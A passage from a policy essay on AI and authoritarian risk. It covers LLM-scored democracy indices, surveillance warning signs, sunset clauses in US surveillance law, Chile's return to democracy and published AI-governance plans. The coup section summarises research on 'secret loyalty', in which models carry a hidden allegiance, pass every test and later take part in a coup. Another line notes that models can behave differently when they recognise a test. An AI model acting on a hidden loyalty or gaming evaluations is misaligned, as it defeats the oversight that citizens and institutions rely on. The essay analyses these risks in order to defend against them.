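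| Country | Position around 2020 | Match with V-Dem, society | Match with V-Dem, state | Agreement between models, society | Agreement between models, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | State dominates | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| China | State dominates | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| France | In the corridor | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| United Kingdom | In the corridor | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
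| United States | In the corridor | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| India | In the corridor | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Zambia | In the corridor | 0.79 | −0.23 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Chile | Returning to the corridor | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Colombia | At its lower edge | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DR Congo | Weak state | −0.30 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Lebanon | Weak state | 0.24 | −0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
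| Somalia | Weak state | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The models' scores for changes in state power have close to zero correlation with V-Dem's data for France, Britain, Iran and the United States, and a negative correlation for three other countries. The models could still be right, because Songhori compared their scores with a V-Dem measure of how much territory the state controls. That measure hardly moves for a country like France, which has controlled nearly all of its territory for a long time, while the models were scoring the growth of taxation, police and bureaucracy. But nobody has confirmed the state scores against an independent source, and a slide toward authoritarian control would show up mainly in those scores.

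Agreement between the models was moderate, at 0.68 overall for the state and 0.66 for society, though Songhori's text gives 0.70 for society. The discrepancy matters because researchers conventionally consider values from 0.67 to 0.8 good enough for tentative conclusions, and 0.66 is just below that range. For American society, agreement was only 0.47, although all four models placed the country inside the corridor.

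Agreement wouldn't prove accuracy anyway, as Songhori acknowledges. The models were trained on much the same texts, almost certainly including V-Dem's scores, so they may share mistakes or reproduce the experts' scores. Someone also has to check the historical explanations given for the scores. Songhori's account of the Congo, for example, has state power peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu didn't become president until 1965.

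The method has a further problem as a guard against concentrated power in AI, because the companies that would need monitoring include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, which made the four models.

### Why a score for each decade can't be an alarm

A country's whole slide toward authoritarian control could happen within the period covered by one of Songhori's scores. A government that seized sweeping powers in 2021 would first affect a score that covers the years to 2030. Nord and colleagues compare the American decline with others of the past 25 years. A fall of the same size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Narendra Modi and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about ten in India and Turkey.

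A sudden seizure of power late in the decade would also be hard to see. If the score reflects the average of the ten years, a 4-point jump in state power in the final year would raise it by only 0.4. Positions typically moved about as much, by 0.3 to 0.5 points, when Songhori repeated the exercise for five countries with the instructions translated into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic.

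Even an exact score couldn't show when a country had left the corridor, because Songhori drew the edges for illustration and set no numerical cutoff. The United States ends inside the edges with a tilt toward the state, but the map can't show how much further it could tilt before leaving the corridor.

The method costs $15 a run, so somebody could run it every month. But the models would have to assess events before historians had sorted out what mattered, and the monthly changes would often be smaller than the differences between the models. It might still work as a cheap way to pick out countries for experts to examine, which is close to what Songhori recommends.

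Annual indices could also be too slow if AI speeds up change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI may bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while many institutions keep to rigid schedules. If ten years of change happened in one, a yearly index would be as slow relative to events as Songhori's decades are now. Their forecast may be wrong, but a government would be unwise to choose a warning system that works only if change is slower than they predict.

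### Signs that come from the AI systems themselves

A faster warning has to come from how officials use particular systems. Moscow introduced Sfera, which lets metro passengers pay with their faces, as a modern convenience. By 2022 the authorities had used it to find and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports these arrests in its comparison of six AI systems in six countries, from conception to current use.

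Three of the others are police systems. Flock Safety's cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 American cities, British police scan crowds from vans with live facial recognition, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. The remaining two are SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. Sania and colleagues looked for features that help authoritarian practices, such as linked databases, police exemptions from privacy law, and unenforced safeguards. They found these in democracies as well as autocracies. None of the features needed a very capable model, so a threshold for frontier models would have missed all of these systems.

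This evidence helps show what to look for, but it can't show which systems lead to authoritarian rule. Sania and colleagues studied only six cases and left the features that restrain abuse for later research. If a warning sign appears in both Amsterdam and Xinjiang, it is weak evidence of a slide toward authoritarian control by itself. The two cases differed far more in what happened afterwards. In Amsterdam, SlimmeCheck's developers found during testing that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens. Evaluation data showed that it did worse than the method it was meant to replace, and the city shut it down. In Xinjiang, officials used simple rules to decide whom to detain, and the system kept growing.

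A good sign should therefore show whether anyone can still check the people who run the system. Five are worth watching.

Police who search Flock's number plate records have to enter a reason, but investigators found that many reasons were too vague to audit. An auditor with access to police files could estimate the share of searches with no genuine case behind them, which would be a useful measure. Outsiders see far less of what intelligence agencies do than of police work.

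**Automated enforcement without appeal.** A person who approves every output of a machine isn't much of a safeguard. According to investigative reports, Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target chosen by the AI system Lavender, which had an error rate of around 10 per cent. The Israeli military maintains that analysts verify targets against international law. The rate at which reviewers overturn a machine's decisions can show whether they are really checking. Suppose a welfare agency knows its fraud detector is wrong about one in ten of the people it accuses. Careful reviewers should overturn roughly one accusation in ten. If they overturn one in 200, the review is a formality.

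**Secret access to the strongest models** is a hard sign to read because limiting access is also a safety measure. OpenAI had good reason to give Astra's full hacking abilities to only a small group of testers. People should worry when a government or company holds such abilities alone and in secret. A useful measure is how many independent bodies, such as a legislature's technical staff or outside evaluators, have the same access. METR can see much of this at Anthropic, but hardly any outsiders can see it in governments, and the Trump administration has kept even its rules for handling frontier models private.

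One sign would be military or government AI that is loyal to individuals. An inspector could test for this by giving a military system an unlawful order that appears to come from the head of state and seeing whether it refuses. But armed forces seldom let outsiders run such tests, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

**The loss of independent oversight** is the easiest sign to see, since dismissed watchdogs, vacant posts and refused inspections usually become visible within days. It also makes the other signs harder to detect, because inspectors supply much of the evidence for them.

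### How AI could make a coup easier

The two signs before the last one come largely from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It argues that every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of them can refuse. If AI can do these jobs, the ruler no longer needs these people's consent.

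Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could make a coup more likely:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state insists that military AI put his commands first, whatever the law says. Competition with other countries gives the armed forces a reason to deploy the systems quickly, with weak safeguards.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company directs its AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. That generation builds it into its successors, until armed forces buy systems that pass every test and then take part in a coup.
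- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, find gaps in the constitution, develop weapons or hack into an army's robots.

These dangers can combine. For instance, a president with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser could learn how to make the army's systems loyal to him without alarming anyone. These dangers can also arise without a failure of alignment.

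Davidson and colleagues analyze AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they assume that armies and governments rely on such systems. They wrote in April 2025 that this would take abilities far beyond those of the time. AI's hacking ability has advanced quickly since then, but robots haven't replaced soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They therefore make a strong case for what could happen but say little about how likely it is, though the protections would have to be in place before anyone could use AI this way.

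One proposed rule, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, comes close to setting the missing threshold for concentrated power. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A legislature could apply the rule by setting a numerical cap on the share of autonomous forces under one person's command and requiring several people to approve any increase.

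### From a sign to a trigger

A threshold for surveillance is no harder to write than one for hacking. Suppose an AI company must report users who seem to be designing pathogens, and the law lets the police use the reports only to investigate that. As Sfera shows, officials may be tempted to use the reports for other purposes. Every three months, an auditor checks what the police were investigating in a random sample of 400 cases in which they used a report. If 1 per cent of all such cases are unrelated to pathogens, perhaps through honest mistakes, she should find about 4 in her sample, and if 5 per cent are unrelated, she should find about 20.

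The law could set the trigger at 12. At the 1 per cent rate, about one sample in a thousand would set off a false alarm, and at the 5 per cent rate the auditor would miss the abuse about one time in fifty. Once she counts 12, the company must send its reports to a judge instead of directly to the police, and the judge passes on only those about pathogens. The police can appeal, and direct reporting resumes after two clean samples in a row.

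This has every part of a decision rule, and it loosens only the power that officials have abused. A broader trigger could be dangerous. If a fall in a country's V-Dem score automatically ended every AI control, the country might lose its protection against pathogens because its president had intimidated the press. The country would also lose outside evaluations of AI companies, and ending those would do nothing for liberty. Only controls that give somebody information about ordinary people or power over them need a trigger.

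A fourteen-month delay makes a democracy index too slow to serve as an alarm, but it is acceptable for a regular review. When a country's score falls sharply, its legislature could be required to re-examine every surveillance power within a set time, whatever the cause of the fall.

### What if the state hides the evidence?

A government sliding toward authoritarian rule could falsify these figures or stop publishing them. It could dismiss the auditor, classify the police files or give her a sample with the damaging cases already removed. The trigger of 12 would then never go off, and the official record would show no problem.

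A partial answer is to treat a missing figure as a bad one. If the auditor can't certify the sample by the deadline, direct reporting to the police stops, as it would if she had found 12 abuses. OpenAI's rule for security alerts puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and a surveillance law can do the same. A government that dismissed the auditor would lose the power it was trying to protect, unless it openly broke the law.

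Secrecy on its own is a weaker signal. Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight and safeguards for the Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems than for the rest. But thanks to outside investigations, they found more technical detail about the Chinese platform than about Flock's, whose design is a trade secret. Missing information may be a sign of a police state or of a company protecting its product. It is a clear warning only if the law required someone to publish it.

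Another answer is to use several sources. If a government had an independent 50 per cent chance of silencing each of five sources, it would silence all five only about 3 per cent of the time. It would probably try to silence them together, so the real figure would be much higher. It helps to choose sources that no single order could silence all at once, such as a court, an opposition-led committee, the company's own engineers and researchers abroad. V-Dem benefits from being based in Sweden, though its experts inside a repressive country may have reason to fear answering honestly.

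Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose. But they argue that he can't remove all of them alone, because companies or other branches of government control some of them. This argument fails if the company's chief executive is part of the plot. They also argue that other protections will be harder to remove once they work well and people understand the reasons for them, and that some leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. The claim about what leaders would think of is a guess about psychology. But even an imperfect protection can force a would-be ruler to act openly while others can still resist.

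When warning signs appear matters more than which indicators are tracked. In 2025 the United States had what V-Dem considers a historic loss of checks and balances, but journalists, researchers and former officials could still document it in detail. A slow slide like that gives people time to notice and respond. A military AI system with secret loyalties might give no sign until it acted. A government has to guard against that danger before deployment, for example by having independent teams examine the training data and code, and by buying critical systems from several suppliers so that one compromised model can't control them all.

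## Can a wrong turn be corrected?

A warning helps only if people can still act on it. If a government lets a dangerous model spread, it can't get the files back, though it may be able to limit the damage. It can quickly repeal a law that gives the police too much power, but the people who use that power may prevent the repeal.

### When the capability is already out

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a weak safeguard within hours or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing the copies.

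Restrictions on hosting still have some use. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many, so most would rent them. If file-sharing sites delete the model and cloud companies refuse to run it, a casual attacker loses the easiest way to use it. These restrictions don't stop an attacker who already has a copy and enough hardware, and the hardware gets cheaper every year.

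Stolen weights may be a little easier to contain, because a thief usually wants to keep them to himself. Investigators might find the few copies, though they could never prove they had found them all. The developer can also use its own copy to work out what the thief can now do, and warn the likely targets.

Nobody can take back a published method, but using one often requires scarce resources. Training a model takes thousands of chips, and making a pathogen takes DNA and a laboratory. Governments can restrict these after publication, so they may have more options with a published method than with a finished model.

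Better defences can reduce the danger from an open model even though the model remains available. Suppose it can attack hospitals through a set of software flaws, and the hospitals fix half of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, fewer than 2 per cent are left. The model will also find new flaws, so this works only if defenders find and fix them faster. A society may therefore be able to recover from the publication of a model that is good at hacking, but perhaps not from the publication of one that can design a pandemic pathogen.

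### Does an emergency power end with the emergency?

The economist Robert Higgs gave a well-known reason for doubt in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a war or a depression, people demand action and the government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, so it keeps more authority than it would have had without the crisis. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. Agencies and businesses that gain from the new powers defend them, courts have approved them, and the public has got used to them. For example, a 1917 law gave the president wartime control over trade with the enemy. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the country.

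American surveillance law is a good test of the argument because Congress attached sunset clauses to several of the powers it created after 11 September 2001. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing" for a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before the Act, the FBI could demand only four types of business record, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six extensions up to June 2015, some for only a few weeks or months.

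From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor. Congress had renewed the section four times between 2009 and 2011 without a public debate about its largest use.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Two of the board's five members still opposed its recommendation to end the programme.

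Section 215 lapsed for a day in June 2015. Congress then renewed it but banned bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask only for those connected to a particular suspect. Liu reports that the agency still had to delete three years' worth of records in 2018 because it had received some without authority. The section expired on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a new version.

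Most of the law then went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. Nobody would expect that from Higgs's argument. But a power that Congress had meant to last about four years had lasted more than eighteen, and a grandfather clause still lets investigators use it in cases that began before it expired.

### A law that expired and a programme that didn't

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. This includes the foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search.

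The section was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republicans failed to pass a five-year extension in the House, so Congress extended it by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, but the Senate declined to take up the bill. A second short extension ran out on 12 June, the day after the House rejected a third by 218 votes to 198. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains that Democrats were refusing to support an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence.

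The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a secret court had approved another year of it on 17 March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until they expire, even if the law has gone. A power that was due to end in April 2026 can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton, who now holds the intelligence post, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Once the approval expires, agencies would generally need a court order for each target. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

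Some leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew FISA Section 702 before their party takes control of Congress in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a push to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. A member who wanted stricter rules would then have to vote against the whole bill to get them. The question was still open as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

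There is also evidence that rules can curb a power without ending it. The FBI searched this data for information about Americans about 57,000 times in 2023 and 7,400 times in 2025, a fall of 87 per cent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) takes these figures from the oversight board's staff, who attribute the fall to reforms including a 2024 law. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the secret court found FBI search filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. Some searches may therefore be missing from the count.

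A legal power can also grow while its wording stays the same. More than two dozen advocacy groups warned Congress in November that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

### Pandemic powers that ended

In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which allowed police and other officials to detain people who might be infectious. Most of its temporary powers expired two years later, as planned, and ministers gave some up early. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which has no expiry date, so a future government could impose them again without asking Parliament for a new power.

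Even China gave up some of its pandemic controls. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That December, after wider protests and as the virus spread out of control, the government dropped mass testing and shut down its national travel-tracking app.

Almost everyone could feel the effects of a lockdown, including the ministers who imposed it, so people pressed hard for it to end. Few Americans noticed any effect on their lives when the NSA collected their phone records. A rule that delays AI products would annoy companies and customers enough that they would keep opposing it. A system that silently reads everyone's conversations with AI models would be more like the phone records collection, so it would need a much stronger guarantee that it will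 end.

### Six ways to end a power, and how each can fail

The main strength of a sunset clause is that the power ends if legislators can't agree to renew it. Sections 215 and 702 both expired because Congress couldn't agree, not because a majority had voted to abolish them. With America's national emergencies, by contrast, disagreement in Congress keeps the power in place, because the president can renew an emergency each year and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it over his veto. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

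A sunset clause can fail because the law is routinely renewed, or because court approvals outlive it. The government can also move the power into permanent law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The state of emergency ended two years later, just after parliament passed an ordinary anti-terrorism law containing milder versions of several emergency powers. Those versions also had a sunset clause, until parliament made them permanent in 2021.

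**Rising majorities** make renewal harder each time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed letting the executive declare an emergency for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could extend it for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70, and all later ones 80. The House voted to renew Section 702 in April 2026 with 55 per cent in favour, enough for Ackerman's first extension but not for his second.

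The rule does little while people are frightened. The French National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. If the danger is real and lasts for years, the rule lets just over a fifth of the legislature end a control that everyone else considers essential. It also has to be in the constitution, because a simple majority could repeal an ordinary law that required 80 per cent.

**Court review** depends on someone knowing they have a complaint. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove the government had intercepted their messages. The secret surveillance court does know about such interception, but it usually hears only the government's side. In March 2026 it found fault with the FBI's search filters but still approved another year of collection. The law gave the government until 13 September to publish the ruling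 or a summary, but IBTimes UK reports that it had published neither by late October.

People can complain about an AI company that refuses to serve them, but they won't know if it has quietly reported them to the police. A law that allows such reports should therefore require someone to tell innocent people afterwards that they were reported. American police must already give notice of ordinary wiretaps, generally within 90 days of the surveillance ending, but Liu notes that foreign intelligence law has no similar rule.

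**Independent inspectors** can lose their jobs. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the oversight board that had judged the phone records programme, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Without a quorum, according to The Record, the board can't open or close projects, though its staff can continue work already approved. In May a judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but a federal appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025). James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to side with the board in November 2026.

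If the law had suspended Section 702 whenever the board lacked a quorum, Trump would have lost it when he emptied the board. A hostile Senate could exploit such a rule by refusing to confirm new members, so the rule would need a short grace period.

**Whistleblower protection** usually covers people who report to an official body. That wouldn't have helped much with the phone records, because the secret court and the intelligence committees of Congress already knew about the programme and had let it continue. Snowden went to journalists instead, and the United States charged him under the Espionage Act. Protection needs to cover reports to at least one recipient who had no part in approving the programme and has the power to make its existence public.

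**Exit conditions** fixed in advance make it harder for a government to keep finding new reasons to extend a control. In February 2021 the British government published four tests for each step out of England's lockdown, covering vaccination, hospital admissions and new variants. It took the last step on 19 July, four weeks later than it had hoped. The tests contained no numbers, so ministers had to judge whether the country had met them. This worked tolerably well when most of the country was impatient for the lockdown to end, but such tests would be a poor safeguard against prolonging a control that few people notice.

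### A control with a way in and a way out

Suppose a regulator counts serious computer break-ins at hospitals in which the attacker used a hosted AI model. If these average more than 20 a month over a quarter, AI companies must check the identity of anyone who asks for help building a cyberattack. Suppose also that these checks halve the number of break-ins, while hospitals gradually improve their defences.

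The next table uses invented figures to compare two rules for lifting the checks. The first lifts them when the number drops below 20 again. The second lifts them only when it drops below 10, which leaves a gap like the one between the river authority's two levels. Each decision takes effect in the following quarter.

| Quarter | Break-ins a month without checks | Count if checks end below 20 | Decision | Count if checks end below 10 | Decision |
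|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | Impose | 30 | Impose |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | Lift | 15 | Keep |
| 3 | 28 | 28 | Impose | 14 | Keep |
| 4 | 26 | 13 | Lift | 13 | Keep |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | Impose | 12 | Keep |
| 6 | 22 | 11 | Lift | 11 | Keep |
| 7 | 18 | 18 | None needed | 9 | Lift |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | None needed | 14 | None needed |

With a single level, the regulator imposes the checks three times and lifts them three times, because it keeps mistaking their effect for the end of the danger. In the third and fifth quarters, just after it lifts them, hospitals suffer 78 more break-ins than they would have under the other rule.

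The exit level is lower than the entry level because the checks themselves reduce the number of break-ins. If they halve it, a count of 10 with the checks in place means there would be about 20 without them, which is the entry level. If they prevented three-quarters of break-ins, the exit level would have to be 5. It should be set slightly lower still, since the count will vary by chance from one quarter to the next.

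The rule also needs a review date, because the regulator may have misjudged the effect of the checks. If they do nothing, the count will be 24 in the fifth quarter instead of 12, and it will have to fall to 10 through better defences alone. A useless control would therefore last longer than a useful one. To prevent this, the checks should end after a year unless the legislature renews them, and whoever wants to renew them should have to show that they work. The regulator could gather the evidence by introducing the checks at some AI companies before others and comparing how often attackers misuse their models. The oversight board asked much the same question about phone records in 2014, after the NSA had been collecting them under Section 215 for more than seven years.

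### Chile and the one misstep

Suleyman writes that a single misstep is enough to fall into the abyss. Chile's return to democracy is evidence against this for missteps into authoritarian control. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the elected government and closed Congress. The dictatorship of General Augusto Pinochet killed or secretly abducted about 3,200 people and tortured tens of thousands. On 11 March 1990, sixteen and a half years after the coup, Pinochet handed the presidency to Patricio Aylwin, the winner of a free election. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, and Chile didn't remove the last unelected senators until 2006.

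Chile's dictatorship ended through its own rules. Its 1980 constitution called for a vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate, who turned out to be Pinochet, should rule for eight more years. The opposition posted observers at polling stations and ran its own count. About 56 per cent of voters voted no. That night, before the government had admitted defeat, the head of the air force told reporters that the "no" side appeared to have won. He and other members of the junta then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros argues that the junta had bound itself, because the commanders of the four services shared power and wanted rules that protected them from one another.

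Chile did recover from dictatorship, but it couldn't bring back the dead, and we can't tell from one case how often countries recover. Chile also had freer neighbours and trading partners, which a world government of the kind Caplan fears would not have.

AI might have closed several of these exits. Pinochet seems to have expected to win. A ruler who used a model to read everyone's messages would know much better whether he was going to lose, and could cancel the vote or try to sway wavering voters. He could also use the model to identify the volunteers organising the count. Most importantly, Pinochet needed the other commanders and their troops. If machines under his control had done the soldiers' work, he could have ignored what the head of the air force told reporters.

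Surveillance technology doesn't yet remove that dependence. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had bought a lot of it and shut down the internet during the protests of July 2024, but she had to flee on 5 August after the army decided not to fire on the crowds. AI also helps people who resist, for instance by finding fraud in published election results, as long as the government can't cut off their access to it.

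How long authoritarian rule lasts matters as much as how often it begins. Suppose a free country has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under authoritarian rule, and then a 5 per cent chance each year of escaping. Authoritarian periods would last 20 years on average, and in the long run the country would be free about 83 per cent of the time. If AI cut the yearly chance of escape to 0.5 per cent, those periods would last 200 years on average and the country would be free only a third of the time. If AI cut it to zero, the country would be in lock-in, a condition that the people living under it can no longer reverse, and Suleyman's warning would be literally true. A legislature that can't make authoritarian rule less likely to begin can still protect the means of escaping it, such as armed forces that need many people's consent to act and elections in which opponents can count the votes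 themselves.

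## Do the most detailed plans supply the missing rules?

Suleyman's ten steps and Harris's four measures omit most of a decision rule, but others have published much longer plans. Five aim mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a sixth set of recommendations aims to preserve free societies. People who fear extinction might well be precise about when to stop AI but vague about who restrains the officials who stop it, while people who fear tyranny might do the reverse. Most of the plans roughly fit that guess, with one large exception.

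### Plans to stop superintelligence

ControlAI outlined its plan a year before publishing *A Narrow Path*. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any AI system, safety evaluations that developers must pass, and a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. *A Narrow Path* arranges similar ideas in three phases. In Phase 0, governments pass laws that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they create international institutions, including a commission, a joint laboratory and a tribunal, so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2, scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that people can control.

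The proposed laws are fairly concrete. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is a campaign to get them passed country by country. Before running a model, companies would have to show that it won't use forbidden abilities. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. Prohibitions in a ControlAI policy brief include bans on AIs improving or developing other AIs and on AIs escaping their designated environments. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds for licences.

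The ban on AI improving AI would apply to work already under way, since Amodei says AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. But the board would still have to define "improve", so an important part of the trigger is missing. Under a strict definition, an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code would break the law, while under a loose one, a company could automate most of its research a piece at a time.

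Miotti and colleagues want the safeguards to hold for twenty years, which is not the same as ending the regulator's powers after twenty years. They want states to agree on the controls because they see dangers in one country imposing them on the rest. Agreement helps stop governments from dominating each other, but it does little to protect a company or citizen whose own regulator abuses its power to refuse licences.

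Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would draw the line at systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people would lose control of such systems. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" that lacks this combination, such as a program that excels at one task but can't do anything else. Developers who combined all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of safer designs would get some protection from lawsuits.

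He would enforce the line with hard caps on computing power, partly through security features built into the chips. An example in an appendix on the Keep the Future Human website limits training a model to 10^27 operations and running it to 10^20 operations a second. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take nearly eight years to reach the training limit, and 250,000 chips together would reach the running limit. The US executive would first ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run above the limit. The government would introduce licensing within about a year.

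This plan has most of a decision rule, including numbers, though the training cap would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less compute. It also has an unusual exit condition, which would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to join. Aguirre is much less specific about how to end the controls when there are good reasons to. He thinks the decision to build more powerful systems should be made "by humanity as a whole", but his summary gives no procedure for making it. He calls the concentration of power a real concern, and courts would hear liability claims, but neither would stop a president from using the chip caps to punish a hostile company.

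Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They favour building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then using it to impose a worldwide halt. They argue that even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to call one.

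An off switch resembles Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism in that governments would create a sweeping power in advance and hope not to use it. It is far less frightening because it stops data centres and doesn't require anyone to wear a camera. But whoever controls it could still threaten to shut down a rival's economy.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that preventing extinction doesn't guarantee liberty. Using their own judgement, they rate each future's risk of loss of control, misuse, war and "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as low, medium or high. They rate their own plan low on the first three risks but medium on lock-in, which is no better than their lock-in rating for a world of lightly regulated companies or one where states sabotage each other's projects. They give a high lock-in rating only to a race by the US government to dominate AI.

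The halt would end when the field had "justified confidence" that it could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. MIRI staff later supplied much of the missing detail in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold for presumed systemic risk. The 10,000 chips would pass that limit in three days. The drafters admit in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) that their numbers are only best guesses and need more study. Starting with best guesses is reasonable, because opponents can dispute a number much more usefully than a call for caution.

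### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that one state will use superintelligence to dominate the others. They argue that its rivals would try to prevent this by spying on its AI project, corrupting its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that failed, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to seize a decisive lead. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

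They combine this deterrence with nonproliferation. Governments would track AI chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse, so that terrorists couldn't get dangerous abilities. They would also compete, for instance by making advanced chips at home.

Each state would decide for itself when a rival's project had become intolerable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of two states has a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking because it wrongly concludes that the other is about to break away. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about one in three. Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable, and they rate the risk of war as high. Security at each project would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival governments see inside and sabotage it.

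Deterrence discourages states from dominating each other, but it does much less to protect citizens from their own governments. A government that used AI to crush its own opposition might give foreign rivals no reason to attack its data centres.

### A deal between the United States and China

The most detailed plan is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group of forecasters, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a history of the years up to 2040, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

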